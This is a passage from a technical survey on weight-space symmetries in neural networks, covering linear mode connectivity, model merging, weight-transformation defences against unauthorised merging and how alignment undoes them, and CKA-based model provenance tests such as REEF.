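*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without first permuting their units. Researchers had generally assumed that width helps because a wider layer has more permutations to choose from. The team made a ResNet-20 32 times wider than usual and averaged pairs of independently trained copies. The averaged network lost about 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 without alignment and about 5.1 after weight matching, though the results varied considerably between pairs. Accuracy also stayed high when the team reordered the units at random before averaging.

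Their explanation is that the averaged network acts as an ensemble of the originals. At the midpoint, the output of layer ℓ is close to

(½)^ℓ · (output of A's layer ℓ + output of B's layer ℓ).

This can happen if A's weight matrices send B's hidden vectors nearly to zero and B's matrices do the same to A's, so that the two networks work side by side without interfering. Such separation is easier when each matrix uses only a few of the available directions, and it failed when Ito and colleagues trained the networks so that the matrices used more. The factor (½)^ℓ makes the final scores very small without changing which class scores highest, but the loss barrier disappears only after the scores are scaled back up. The experiments show that two networks can have a low barrier between them even if their units do not correspond. Because the experiments used small image datasets, they do not show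 that language models of ordinary width behave this way.

### Matched units are similar, but not the same

Jordan and colleagues found that matched units in independent networks typically have a correlation of about 0.4. Averaging such units makes their signals weaker. If X₁ and X₂ are the inputs to two matched units, with equal variance and correlation ρ, then

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (1 + ρ)/2 · Var(X₁).

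With ρ = 0.4, the variance falls by 30%. The formula is exact only for the first hidden layer, but measurements show that the loss of variance gets worse with depth. In an averaged network with 35 layers, almost no variance was left by the end, so the last layers produced nearly the same values for every input. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse.

The REPAIR correction measures the mean and standard deviation of each unit in the two original networks over the training data. It then rescales and shifts each unit of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the average of the originals'. This reduced the barrier that remained after alignment from 76% to 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and left a barrier of 1.5% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

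The correction changes the averaged weights, so the repaired network no longer lies on the straight line between the originals. REPAIR's results therefore suggest something weaker than the conjecture, namely that independently trained networks learn units similar enough to combine. A correlation of 0.4 is far below what we would see if the networks differed only in the order of their units.

### Networks built without interchangeable units

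If interchangeable units cause the barriers, networks without such units should have lower barriers. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* by holding some of each unit's incoming weights at fixed random values during training. Each unit had a different set of fixed positions, so no two units were interchangeable. The two networks in each pair had the same fixed weights but different random starting values for the rest.

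| Network, trained on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, no alignment | Ordinary, aligned with Git Re-Basin | With fixed weights, no alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The numbers are loss barriers at the midpoint. They support the idea that unit order causes much of the barrier, although Lim and colleagues note that other properties of their networks may also contribute. Pairs trained with the fixed weights were often about as far apart in weight space as ordinary pairs, so a low barrier does not require a small distance.

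Making units formally different does not always ensure that separately trained networks compute the same features in the same units. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain that a unit that cannot read one pixel of an image may be able to recover that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels, so units with different restrictions can still compute the same functions on real data. In their analysis, a feature goes to the same unit in every training run if other units would need much larger weights to compute it, because training tends to favour small weights.

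### Wider symmetries in transformers

Reordering units removes only some of the differences that symmetries can create. In the swapped and rescaled version of the small network, the unit (3, −1) has become (30, −10), with an outgoing weight of 0.5. Weight matching still restores the order. Averaging that unit with the original then gives incoming weights (16.5, −5.5) and an outgoing weight of 2.75. For the input (1, −3), the midpoint outputs 33 · 2.75 = 90.75 instead of 30.

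Transformers have more symmetries of this kind, including rotations of the residual stream. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, combined one rotation of the stream with permutations of the feed-forward units and the attention heads. To avoid aligning the coordinates inside each head, they compared heads by their query-key and value-output products, which invertible changes inside a head do not affect. They chose an initial alignment from the weights, then trained it on data to lower the loss of models near the midpoint between the two networks. Every change they applied preserved the original model's function.

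| Model and data | No alignment | Learned permutations only | Learned permutations and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2, BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

A barrier of 0.41 in a language model means that the midpoint typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than the originals do. The models were small, with six layers and a width of 256 or 512. The permutations barely changed during the learning stage, and most of the improvement over the initial alignment came from small adjustments to the rotation. This suggests that a better way to choose the rotation from the weights alone could close much of the gap.

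Tran and colleagues also aligned the coordinates inside each attention head, using only the changes that each type of position encoding allows. When they replaced just the first attention layer of two six-layer models and retrained it, their full method left 7–12% of the original barrier, while matching only the order of the heads left 41–96%. The two models shared all their other weights, so this is a much easier test than connecting fully independent models.

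When they instead retrained all the attention and feed-forward blocks from new random weights, they found linear connectivity only on small datasets. They did not find it on ImageNet or on three larger text collections, WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word, despite many attempts with different head orders and random seeds. Tran and colleagues suggest that connectivity may not hold consistently in large models, but they cannot rule it out, because no one can yet verify that an alignment is the best possible and there may be undiscovered symmetries.

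*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) found that permutations alone were enough to connect models in which each token uses only some of several parallel blocks, or experts. However, the conjecture remains unproven for independently trained large language models.

### Models that share a training history

Models with a common origin usually need no alignment. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for some time, made two copies, and finished training each on the same data in a different random order. When they made the copies before any training, so that the copies shared only their random starting weights, all but the smallest network had a large barrier. Error near the middle of the line between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier was under 2 percentage points of error when they made the copies after 3% of training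 for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or after 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Fine-tuning normally begins long after that point. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet model twice on each of several image collections and found no barrier between the two results. Pairs of networks trained from random weights did have barriers between them, even when both networks started from the same random weights. On clip-art images, two fine-tuned models were 178 units apart in weight space, while two trained from random weights were 822 apart. On chest X-rays the two distances were much more similar, at 200 and 255, so distance alone would have been a less reliable sign of shared origin.

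Fine-tuned language models can be an exception. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models fine-tuned from the same base can end up in a few separate low-loss regions with barriers between them. When the researchers used the Git Re-Basin methods to align the units within each attention head, the best match was the order the units already had. The models had kept their common unit order even though they were no longer linearly connected.

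### Unit order as a trace of the random start

Unit order can reveal a model's origin because ordinary training favors no particular order. Developers normally draw the starting weights of every hidden unit in a layer from the same distribution, so every ordering of those units is equally likely. SGD and Adam apply the same update rule to every unit, so every ordering remains equally likely after training. Bürgin and colleagues explain that the random starting weights determine which unit in such a layer learns which feature.

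If we match the hidden units of two independent models, every order is equally likely to be the best match, even if both models learned from the same data and have very similar units. On average, only one unit will match the unit in the same position, whether the layer has ten units or 3,072. In the larger layer, the chance that ten or more units match this way is about one in nine million.

A low barrier after alignment is poor evidence of common origin, since independent models can have one too. A low barrier before alignment is more suggestive, but Ito and colleagues found one between very wide networks that shared no starting weights. It is much stronger evidence if the models' units are in the same order before alignment, and Zhu and colleagues base a statistical test on this.

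Agreement between two models' weights can be evidence that the models are related, but a lack of agreement does not show that they are independent, because anyone can reorder a model's hidden units without changing its function. A high barrier between two models does not show independence either, since Frankle and colleagues found high barriers between copies of the same network that they had separated at the start of training.

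The argument also applies only to units that the architecture treats alike. Two independent networks with the same fixed weights, like those of Lim and colleagues, could learn the same features in the same positions. Query and key coordinates in a model with rotary encoding raise a similar problem, because each pair turns at its own speed and independent models might use the slow pairs for similar purposes. Even for ordinary hidden units, agreement in unit order shows that two models share starting weights, but not that one developer copied the other's trained model. Two developers who ran the same initialization code with the same random seed would start with identical weights, and their models could agree for that reason alone.

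## Merging checkpoints and releasing weights that resist it

Developers often combine several fine-tuned models into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, without further training. Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, put the number of merged models on Hugging Face at nearly 30,000. Merging works because fine-tunes of one base model normally keep its coordinates, so weights at the same position in each file belong to the same unit. To stop outsiders from merging or editing a released model, several groups have proposed publishing a functionally equivalent copy in different coordinates, which breaks this correspondence.

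### Averaging and adding fine-tunes of one base

The simplest merge, a model soup, averages the weights of several models that a developer has fine-tuned from one base with different training settings. Task arithmetic can also combine models fine-tuned for different tasks. It subtracts the base weights from each fine-tuned model to get a task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base, and adds the task vectors back to the base:

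θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ).

The factor λ sets the strength of the merge, and λ = 1/n gives the plain average. Later methods try to reduce conflicts between tasks. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, TIES-Merging. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, chooses one sign for each weight, and averages the changes with that sign.

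Merging models fine-tuned on different tasks usually lowers accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an image model, ViT-B/32, on eight classification tasks. Eight separate models, each fine-tuned and tested on one task, averaged 88.8% accuracy. Merging them into a single model with task arithmetic reduced the average to 67.2%, while a newer method, LOT Merging, reached 79.2%.

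The small network from earlier sections shows why merging depends on the order of the units. Its units have incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, −1) and outgoing weights (2, 5). Suppose fine-tuning for one task raises the second outgoing weight to 6, and fine-tuning for another raises the first to 3. For the input (1, −3), only the second unit is active, with a value of 6, so the two fine-tuned models output 36 and 30. Their average has outgoing weights (2.5, 5.5) and outputs 33. If the first model's developer publishes it with its units swapped, it still outputs 36, but averaging it with the second model gives both units incoming weights (2, 0.5), and the merged model outputs only 4.

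The same thing happens with any permutation, rotation or rescaling g. Someone who subtracts the base from the published copy g·θ₁ gets

g·θ₁ − θ_base = g·τ₁ + (g·θ_base − θ_base).

The first term is the task vector in the new coordinates. The bracketed term is unrelated to the task and can be far larger, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. Guo and colleagues found that the base weights were typically a hundred to a thousand times larger than the task vector.

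### Merging models with different bases

Models trained from separate random starts have no common unit order, so anyone merging them has to align them first, for example with Git Re-Basin. Language models from different developers often differ in width, depth and vocabulary as well. The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) concludes that merging such models remains largely unsolved at large scale. Permutations are also a poor fit for this task because, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they require every unit in one model to have exactly one counterpart in the other.

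ZipIt, a 2023 method for image networks, relaxes this assumption by also combining similar units within one network. It can stop merging partway through the layers, so the two networks share their early layers and keep separate later ones. The merged network is then larger than either original.

Optimal transport instead divides units into shares. Suppose a target layer has two units and a source layer has three. Each target unit receives 1/2 of the total, and each source unit contributes 1/3. The first target unit might take all of the first source unit and half of the second, leaving the rest for the other target unit. The mismatch between two units is 1 minus the correlation between their outputs on the same inputs, and the method looks for the shares that minimize the total mismatch, weighted by share size. If both layers have the same number of units, at least one ordinary permutation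 always achieves this minimum.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, use this technique to move weights from a large language model into a smaller one with a different architecture. They run both models on a small set of inputs, compute a transport plan for every pair of layers, and use the costs of those plans to decide which layers correspond. Let Q_in and Q_out be the plans for a layer's inputs and outputs, and W the large model's matrix. The product

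Q_out W Q_inᵀ

then has the right size for the small model. Multiplying by it converts the small model's vector into the large model's coordinates, applies the large model's weights and converts the result back. Cui and colleagues blend these weights only into the units that are most active on the chosen inputs. They can then train the small model's own weights while holding the transferred part fixed.

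They report consistent gains over the original small models in languages such as Malay and Cantonese. The comparison does not measure how much of the large model's ability survives the transfer. Some of it is probably lost, because a plan that splits units is not a symmetry, so the transferred weights no longer compute exactly the same function as the large model. Theus and colleagues' alignment did not remove the loss barrier even between two small GPT-2 models of the same shape.

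### Several origins in one file

A merged model descends from every model that went into it, so a provenance test that returns a single parent is incomplete. If the parents are fine-tunes of one base, a raw comparison will easily find the base, because most of the merged weights come from it. The individual fine-tunes are harder to find because they contribute only small differences. An examiner who has the base and the candidate parents can subtract the base from the merged model and check whether the remainder is a weighted sum of the candidates' task vectors. After plain task arithmetic, the remainder is exactly such a sum, apart from rounding, but TIES-Merging or further training makes the match less exact.

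Signals that developers plant in a model may not survive a merge. Cong, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, carried out the first study of this problem, using merges of Llama 2-7B-Chat and the mathematics model WizardMath-7B. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, cite that study as evidence that merging can make watermarks ineffective. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unmerging*, say that responses a developer has trained into a model can sometimes still appear after merging. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* reports that when developers build watermarks for generated text into open weights, merging strongly removes them, and it proposes an adversarial training method to make them last.

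### Equivalent copies that do not merge

Watermarks and fingerprints can at best reveal an unauthorised merge afterwards. Wei and colleagues tried to prevent merging with PaRaMS, which applies two kinds of symmetry to a fine-tuned model before release. It reorders the hidden units of each feed-forward block to move the weights as far from the base model's as possible, the opposite of what Git Re-Basin does. It also multiplies each query coordinate by a random factor and divides the matching key coordinate by the same factor, and it rescales values and outputs in the same way.

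In one test, Wei and colleagues merged a ViT-B/32 model fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers with six models for other tasks. Protection reduced the merged model's accuracy from 84.1% to 7.1%. In another, they merged a Llama 2 emotion classifier with a general instruction-following model, and protection reduced the merged model's accuracy on emotions from 97.6% to 21.4%.

Wang and colleagues' method, MergeLock, changes only the attention heads. It gives each head its own pair of random invertible matrices, one for the queries and keys and one for the values and outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the query and key weights an average distance of 0.3 from the base. PaRaMS increased this to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3. The researchers then merged a ViT-B/32 model for recognising scenes with each of seven other fine-tunes in turn. Average accuracy was 78.1% without protection and 3.8% with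 MergeLock. The matrices serve as a secret key, so the developer can let chosen users restore the original weights and merge them normally.

MergeBarrier, by Li and colleagues, looks for the rotation of queries and keys that moves a merged model's weights furthest from the original. Flipping every sign would move them furthest, but the original numbers would still be easy to read, so the method flips only some directions. It also replaces the activation function in the feed-forward blocks with a polynomial approximation. This replacement changes the output slightly and requires different arithmetic when the model runs, so it is not a symmetry.

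All three groups leave the rotary encoding matrix out of their formulas for the attention scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the only query-key symmetries in rotary models are rotating and scaling each coordinate pair. Scaling the two coordinates of a pair by different factors, or applying a general invertible matrix, would therefore change the function of a Llama or Qwen model. The value-output changes do not have this problem.

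A provenance test can also fail on a protected copy, because a direct comparison of their weights may no longer link the copy to its base. Developers who use these methods have a legitimate reason to publish weights in unfamiliar coordinates, so such coordinates alone are not evidence that someone copied a model and tried to hide it.

### Alignment with the public base

The base model is still in the original coordinates, so an outsider can align the protected copy with it. Wei and colleagues tested this against PaRaMS, and the merged model's accuracy recovered from 7.1% to 80.3%. Setting a random 10% of the weights to zero before release limited the recovery to 64.4%, but it also lowered the protected model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%, so the released copy was no longer functionally equivalent to the original.

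Guo and colleagues recovered almost all of the performance lost to MergeLock by allowing the full range of linear changes when aligning the models. MergeLock had looked stronger in Wang and colleagues' earlier alignment test, which recovered between 1.2 and 15.4 percentage points, depending on the protected task. That test considered only rotations, whereas most invertible matrices also stretch the coordinates.

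| Defence | ViT-B/32 merge | After alignment | Qwen2-7B merge | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | – | 49.1 | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.5 | 66.4 | 3.1 | 48.9 |
| MergeLock | 5.1 | 66.4 | 2.3 | 49.0 |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 47.1 |

The scores are for the protected model's task. For ViT-B/32 they are average accuracies, and for the language model Qwen2-7B they are averages over tests of instruction following, mathematics and programming. Guo and colleagues treated every model the same way, without knowing which were protected. Combining all three defences did not help much, since alignment still brought the ViT-B/32 score back to 60.7.

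Alignment works because the protected weights are mostly the base weights transformed by a symmetry. Guo and colleagues prove that alignment exactly restores the order of hidden units if the task vector is smaller than half the distance between the base and its nearest reordered copy. For attention, they prove only that the error is no larger than the task vector. Discarding the fine-tuning of the attention weights would produce an error of that size, so the theorem does not guarantee that alignment recovers any of it. The measured scores are better evidence that the recovered models are useful.

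Any design that changes a model's coordinates has this weakness. The change stops a merge only if other people hold models in the old coordinates, which they usually do because the base model is public. If the developer had published only a transformed version of the base, every fine-tune would inherit the new coordinates, and the fine-tunes would merge with one another as usual.

An outsider can also avoid using the protected model's coordinates. Wei and colleagues used the model to label new data, fine-tuned the public base on those labels, and merged the result, which reached 82.3%. They consider this impractical because it needs suitable data and takes more resources than fine-tuning a new model directly.

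### Building the resistance into training

Because alignment depends on the fine-tuned model staying close to its base, Guo and colleagues also trained models to move further from it. Their method penalises attention weights that are too close to the base's, then applies secret invertible matrices as before. Merges with the protected ViT-B/32 models scored 4.6% without alignment and 27.4% with it. The protected models averaged 88.1% on their own tasks, compared with 88.8% for ordinary fine-tunes.

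Chen and colleagues' method, MergeGuard, first trains the model to spread the important changes over many weights, then partly reverses selected changes. It does not use symmetry. They report that it reduced the merged model's accuracy on traffic signs from 86.8% to 12.2% for a larger image model, ViT-L/14. Guo and colleagues found a similar result on traffic signs, but much weaker protection on other tasks. On texture recognition, the merged model scored 64.7% with MergeGuard and 65.7% without it.

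Symmetry-based defences also need access to all the weights. Many developers publish only a LoRA adapter, which stores a fine-tuning update as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = UVᵀ, for users to add to the base weights. The base weights stay in their old coordinates, so a symmetry transformation applied only to the adapter does not cancel out, and the model's outputs change. When Jang, Kim and colleagues applied MergeLock to ViT-B/32 adapters in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026), accuracy fell from 88.1% to 6.3% before any merging. An adapter version of PaRaMS preserved accuracy but had almost no effect on merges.

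Their alternative, TRAP², takes advantage of the fact that averaging n models multiplies each update by 1/n. It trains the update to work at full strength and fail at other strengths, by minimising

L(θ_base + ΔW) − λ · average of w(s) L(θ_base + sΔW),

where s varies over values away from 1, w(s) balances their influence, and λ here sets how strongly to penalise good performance at the wrong strength. The protected adapters kept an accuracy of 88.1%. When Jang and colleagues merged one with seven unprotected adapters by task arithmetic, the average accuracy was 23.1%, compared with 48.3% without protection and 42.5% for the base alone. Other merging methods gave up to 41.6%. Fine-tuning the merged model on task data raised it to 45.5%, still well below the 56.9% that an unprotected merge reached.

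Training-based methods change the function the model computes, even if its accuracy stays nearly the same, so an auditor would have to evaluate the protected model separately.

### Secret coordinates

*Secret Coordinates* (Choi, 2026), a student report for an MIT course, extends the idea from merging to editing. A developer chooses a secret change of coordinates as a key and publishes the transformed weights. Someone with the key can undo the change, make a simple edit and apply the change again, while outsiders have to edit in the published coordinates. This is meant to make certain edits harder without the key, and Choi measures success by the ratio between the effort needed with and without it.

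The main theorem concerns a network with no activation function, f(x) = BAx, whose hidden layer has d units. The developer draws a random orthogonal matrix R and publishes RA and BRᵀ, whose product is still BA. Suppose that a useful edit scales each hidden feature by its own factor:

f_D(x) = B(I + D)Ax.

D is a diagonal matrix, so the edit needs only d numbers. In the published coordinates, the same edit is RDRᵀ, which usually has no zero entries. An outsider who edits with one factor per visible coordinate can match only the diagonal of RDRᵀ. For example, suppose there are two units, D has diagonal entries 1 and −1, and R is a rotation by 45 degrees. The diagonal of RDRᵀ is then zero, so the outsider reproduces none of the edit.

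Choi calculates how much an outsider captures on average when D is trace-free, meaning that its diagonal entries s₁, …, s_d add up to zero. (Scaling every feature equally looks the same in all coordinates, so no rotation can hide it.) The i-th diagonal entry of RDRᵀ is the sum of sₐRᵢₐ² over all a. Each row of R is a random vector x of length 1, for which xₐ⁴ averages 3/(d(d + 2)) and xₐ²x_b² averages 1/(d(d + 2)). Squaring the sum and taking the average gives

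E[(RDRᵀ)ᵢᵢ²] = (3 Σₐ sₐ² + Σₐ≠b sₐs_b) / (d(d + 2)).

Because the entries add up to zero, the second sum equals −Σₐ sₐ², which leaves 2 Σₐ sₐ² / (d(d + 2)). Adding up all d diagonal entries, the visible diagonal contains on average

2/(d + 2)

of the edit's squared size. For d = 4,096, this is 2/4,098, or about 0.05%.

Choi also considers an edit confined to separate blocks of coordinates, as a simplified model of attention heads. H equal blocks contain 1/H of the entries in a full matrix, so after a random rotation, an outsider who edits within the visible blocks captures about 1/H of the edit, or about 3% with 32 heads. Choi's samples of random rotations agreed with both predictions.

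These figures do not carry over directly to a transformer. A rotation that mixes heads would change the function, so Choi recommends changes within heads and reorderings of whole heads. After these changes, an edit to one head still affects only one head, and an outsider can still make it. Hidden units in a gated feed-forward block can only be reordered and rescaled, and an edit that multiplies each unit by its own factor still does so afterward. The theorem is more relevant to the values inside a head, which a developer can rotate freely. With 128 coordinates, the average visible share would be 2/130, or about 1.5%. The 0.05% figure could apply to edits that scale the coordinates of a residual stream of width 4,096.

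Secret coordinates cannot raise the rank of an update. If a developer replaces a matrix W with SWT⁻¹, where S and T are invertible, an update UVᵀ becomes

S(UVᵀ)T⁻¹ = (SU)(T⁻ᵀV)ᵀ,

in which T⁻ᵀ is the transpose of T⁻¹. The new factors have as many columns as the old ones, so a LoRA adapter of the same rank can still represent the update. For example, an edit to 10 of 4,096 hidden features takes 10 numbers with the key and 2 × 4,096 × 10 = 81,920 without it. This is a large ratio, but an ordinary adapter of rank 16 on a matrix of that size already has 131,072 weights. Full fine-tuning has no rank limit at all.

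Choi also considers changes that stretch some directions far more than others. Every edit remains possible, but these changes can slow training in the published coordinates. An outsider can compensate by training for more steps or using a method that rescales the gradients.

Choi says that the approach does not make open-weight models secure in general. It does not stop dense adapters, full fine-tuning, distillation or attacks through prompts, and it fails if the key leaks. The experiments use toy settings, mostly small linear models, and Choi leaves tests on real transformer components to future work. Choi also notes that aligning a model to a public reference model can recover the hidden coordinates. Guo and colleagues' results show that such alignment already works well for ordinary fine-tunes of a public base.

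## Comparing internal representations instead of weights

Aligning two models' weights requires searching for the right permutation or rotation. An examiner can often avoid this search by running both models on the same inputs and comparing their activations, the vectors the models compute while processing an input. A change of coordinates can alter every number in these vectors while preserving the distances and angles between them, so activation comparisons work well despite symmetries. But similar activations don't prove a shared origin, because models with separate origins can also arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

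### Comparing inputs instead of units

For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the small network from earlier sections has hidden values (1, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 0). Subtracting their average, (1, 1), leaves the vectors (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The table gives the dot product of every pair.

| Input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
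| (0, 0) | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Swapping the two hidden units turns the vectors into (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), but every dot product stays the same. An examiner who compares two such tables therefore doesn't need to know which units correspond between the networks. The networks can have different numbers of units, because each table has one row and one column per input.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, turned this idea into a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a matrix with one row per input and one column per coordinate of the first model's activations, after subtracting each column's average. Let Y be the same for the second model. Then XXᵀ and YYᵀ are tables of dot products like the one above, and linear CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

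CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

If someone changes the first model's coordinates by an orthogonal matrix Q, X becomes XQ, and the table of dot products does not change:

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Multiplying all of X by the same number c multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by c², so CKA stays the same. An invertible change can still change CKA if it stretches some directions more than others. In the swapped and rescaled version of the small network, one unit's values are ten times larger than in the original. The CKA between the two networks on these three inputs is 0.95 instead of 1, even though they compute the same function.

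Kornblith and colleagues did not ignore all invertible changes, because a score that did would be the same for every pair of models with at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. With that many coordinates, an invertible matrix can normally turn any arrangement of the inputs into any other. Provenance tests often use 200 prompts and activations with thousands of coordinates, so such a score could not distinguish between models in those tests.

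The restriction matters little if the examiner takes activations from the residual stream. The known symmetries inside attention heads and feed-forward blocks don't change the stream. Those that do change it reorder, rotate, reflect, or uniformly scale it, and CKA is invariant to all of these changes.

### REEF and the first results

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used CKA to test whether one language model derives from another. They first tried a classifier trained on Llama 2-7B's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. It was about 80% accurate on models fine-tuned from Llama 2-7B, but close to chance on unrelated models. However, such a classifier accepts only vectors of a fixed width and fails if someone reorders the coordinates, whereas CKA can compare representations of different widths and is unaffected by reordering.

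REEF runs both models on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and computes linear CKA between their activations at layer 18. In the original tests, models derived from Llama 2-7B averaged 0.9973 against it, and unrelated models averaged 0.2223. Llemma-7B, a Llama 2 model trained on a further 700 billion tokens, scored 0.9962. Models with whole units and layers pruned scored at least 0.9278. Permuted copies of three models scored 1.0000 against their originals, while the cosine similarity of the raw weights fell to zero.

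These permutation results do not extend to rotations in every implementation. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) describes a REEF convention that also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across the prompts. This removes differences in scale between coordinates, but makes the score depend on which coordinates the model uses. In the three-input example, rotating the hidden vectors by 45 degrees leaves plain CKA at 1 but lowers the standardized score to 0.89.

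### High scores for unrelated models

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to find corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts, and it did so where earlier measures failed. Independently trained models can therefore score high by design, which is a false match for someone trying to establish whether one model came from another.

Zeng and colleagues ran REEF on 90 pairs of independent models while testing AWM, their own method, which aligns two models before comparing their weights. Identical models score 100 on REEF. The 45 pairs of models with about 7 billion weights averaged 42, and the 45 pairs with about 13 billion averaged 47. Scores varied widely between pairs. Mistral and OLMo scored 10.6, while the first and second versions of OpenLLaMA scored 95.3. OpenLLaMA copies the architecture of Meta's Llama but starts from its own random weights. Its 13-billion-weight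 version scored 96.2 with Llama 2-13B. At the smaller size, OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 scored 94.8, although Zhang and colleagues had reported that REEF distinguishes the smaller pair.

Zeng and colleagues also tested REEF on 60 related pairs. Overall, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 77.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. REEF separated ordinary fine-tunes from unrelated models perfectly, but it did no better than chance on "upcycled" models, whose developers had copied a base model's feed-forward blocks into several experts and trained further. The average therefore depends heavily on which kinds of derived model are tested.

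The choice of prompts also affects REEF's scores. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama 2-7B with seven unrelated models on five datasets, and REEF's scores reached 0.6783 on the sentiment dataset SST2. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the gap between related and unrelated models shrank from about 0.8 on TruthfulQA to about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements.

### Too few prompts for too many coordinates

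Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, identified two causes of false matches. One is a statistical bias that appears when activations have many more dimensions than there are prompts. They generated two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors, each vector with 8,192 dimensions, and the CKA between the sets was 0.976.

A rough calculation explains why. Suppose each model gives n inputs d random coordinates, all with average 0 and variance 1. The dot product of a vector with itself is about d, while the dot product of two different vectors is typically only about √d in size. Each table of dot products therefore has n diagonal entries close to d and roughly n² other entries whose squares average d. The diagonal entries match between the two models even though nothing else does, so

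CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n).

With d = 8,192 and n = 200, this gives 0.976, the value Tang and colleagues measured. For a model of width 4,096, an examiner would need about 78,000 prompts to bring the score of random data down to 0.05.

Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and makes small corrections for the removed entries. It reduced the score for the random vectors to 0.001. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) had reported the same problem in comparisons between image networks and brain recordings. Shuffling the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong image barely changed the ordinary CKA score but reduced the debiased score to zero.

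### Similarity that comes from training

Debiasing does not solve the problem for real language models. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen series, none derived from another. The debiased scores for pairs of these models ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. Zhang and colleagues had treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, so every pair would have been a false match.

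To see how much of this similarity came from the architecture, Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights in the seven models with random values, and the average fell to 0.46. Training therefore accounted for a large part of the original score. The remaining similarity may be due to all the models still processing the same text.

They then ran REEF on the base and instruction-tuned versions of all seven models. Related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718. Debiasing lowered these averages to 0.801 and 0.646, but the two groups' scores still overlapped. Base Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with base Qwen2.5-7B. The modest effect of debiasing suggests that the activations of trained models vary mainly along a limited number of directions, so the bias is much smaller than for random data.

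Tang and colleagues connect these results with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data or from images instead of text. If the hypothesis is correct, false matches could become more common as models improve.

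The evidence for the hypothesis partly depends on the same flawed measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider models get higher CKA scores by chance, and that deeper models do too if researchers report only the best match among all pairs of layers. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling one model's inputs and counting a score only if it exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. After the correction, the reported convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared.

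Models still tended to agree on which inputs are closest to one another, though not on how far apart those inputs are. Neighbour measures also have a much lower chance level. If an examiner compares the 10 nearest neighbours of each of 200 inputs, unrelated data share about 5% of those neighbours, whatever the width. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

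Gröger and colleagues' findings are consistent with the average of 0.69. They asked whether similarity between image and language models grows with size, while Tang and colleagues measured how similar several language models are on the same text. Comparing against shuffled inputs would not explain away this similarity, because the models really do arrange the inputs alike. An examiner needs to know how high independent models typically score, which random data cannot show.

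### Choosing the nearest base

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) tested fingerprinting methods on 48 models derived from six base families. REEF identified the correct family every time, as did HuRef, an earlier fingerprint built from products of weight matrices.

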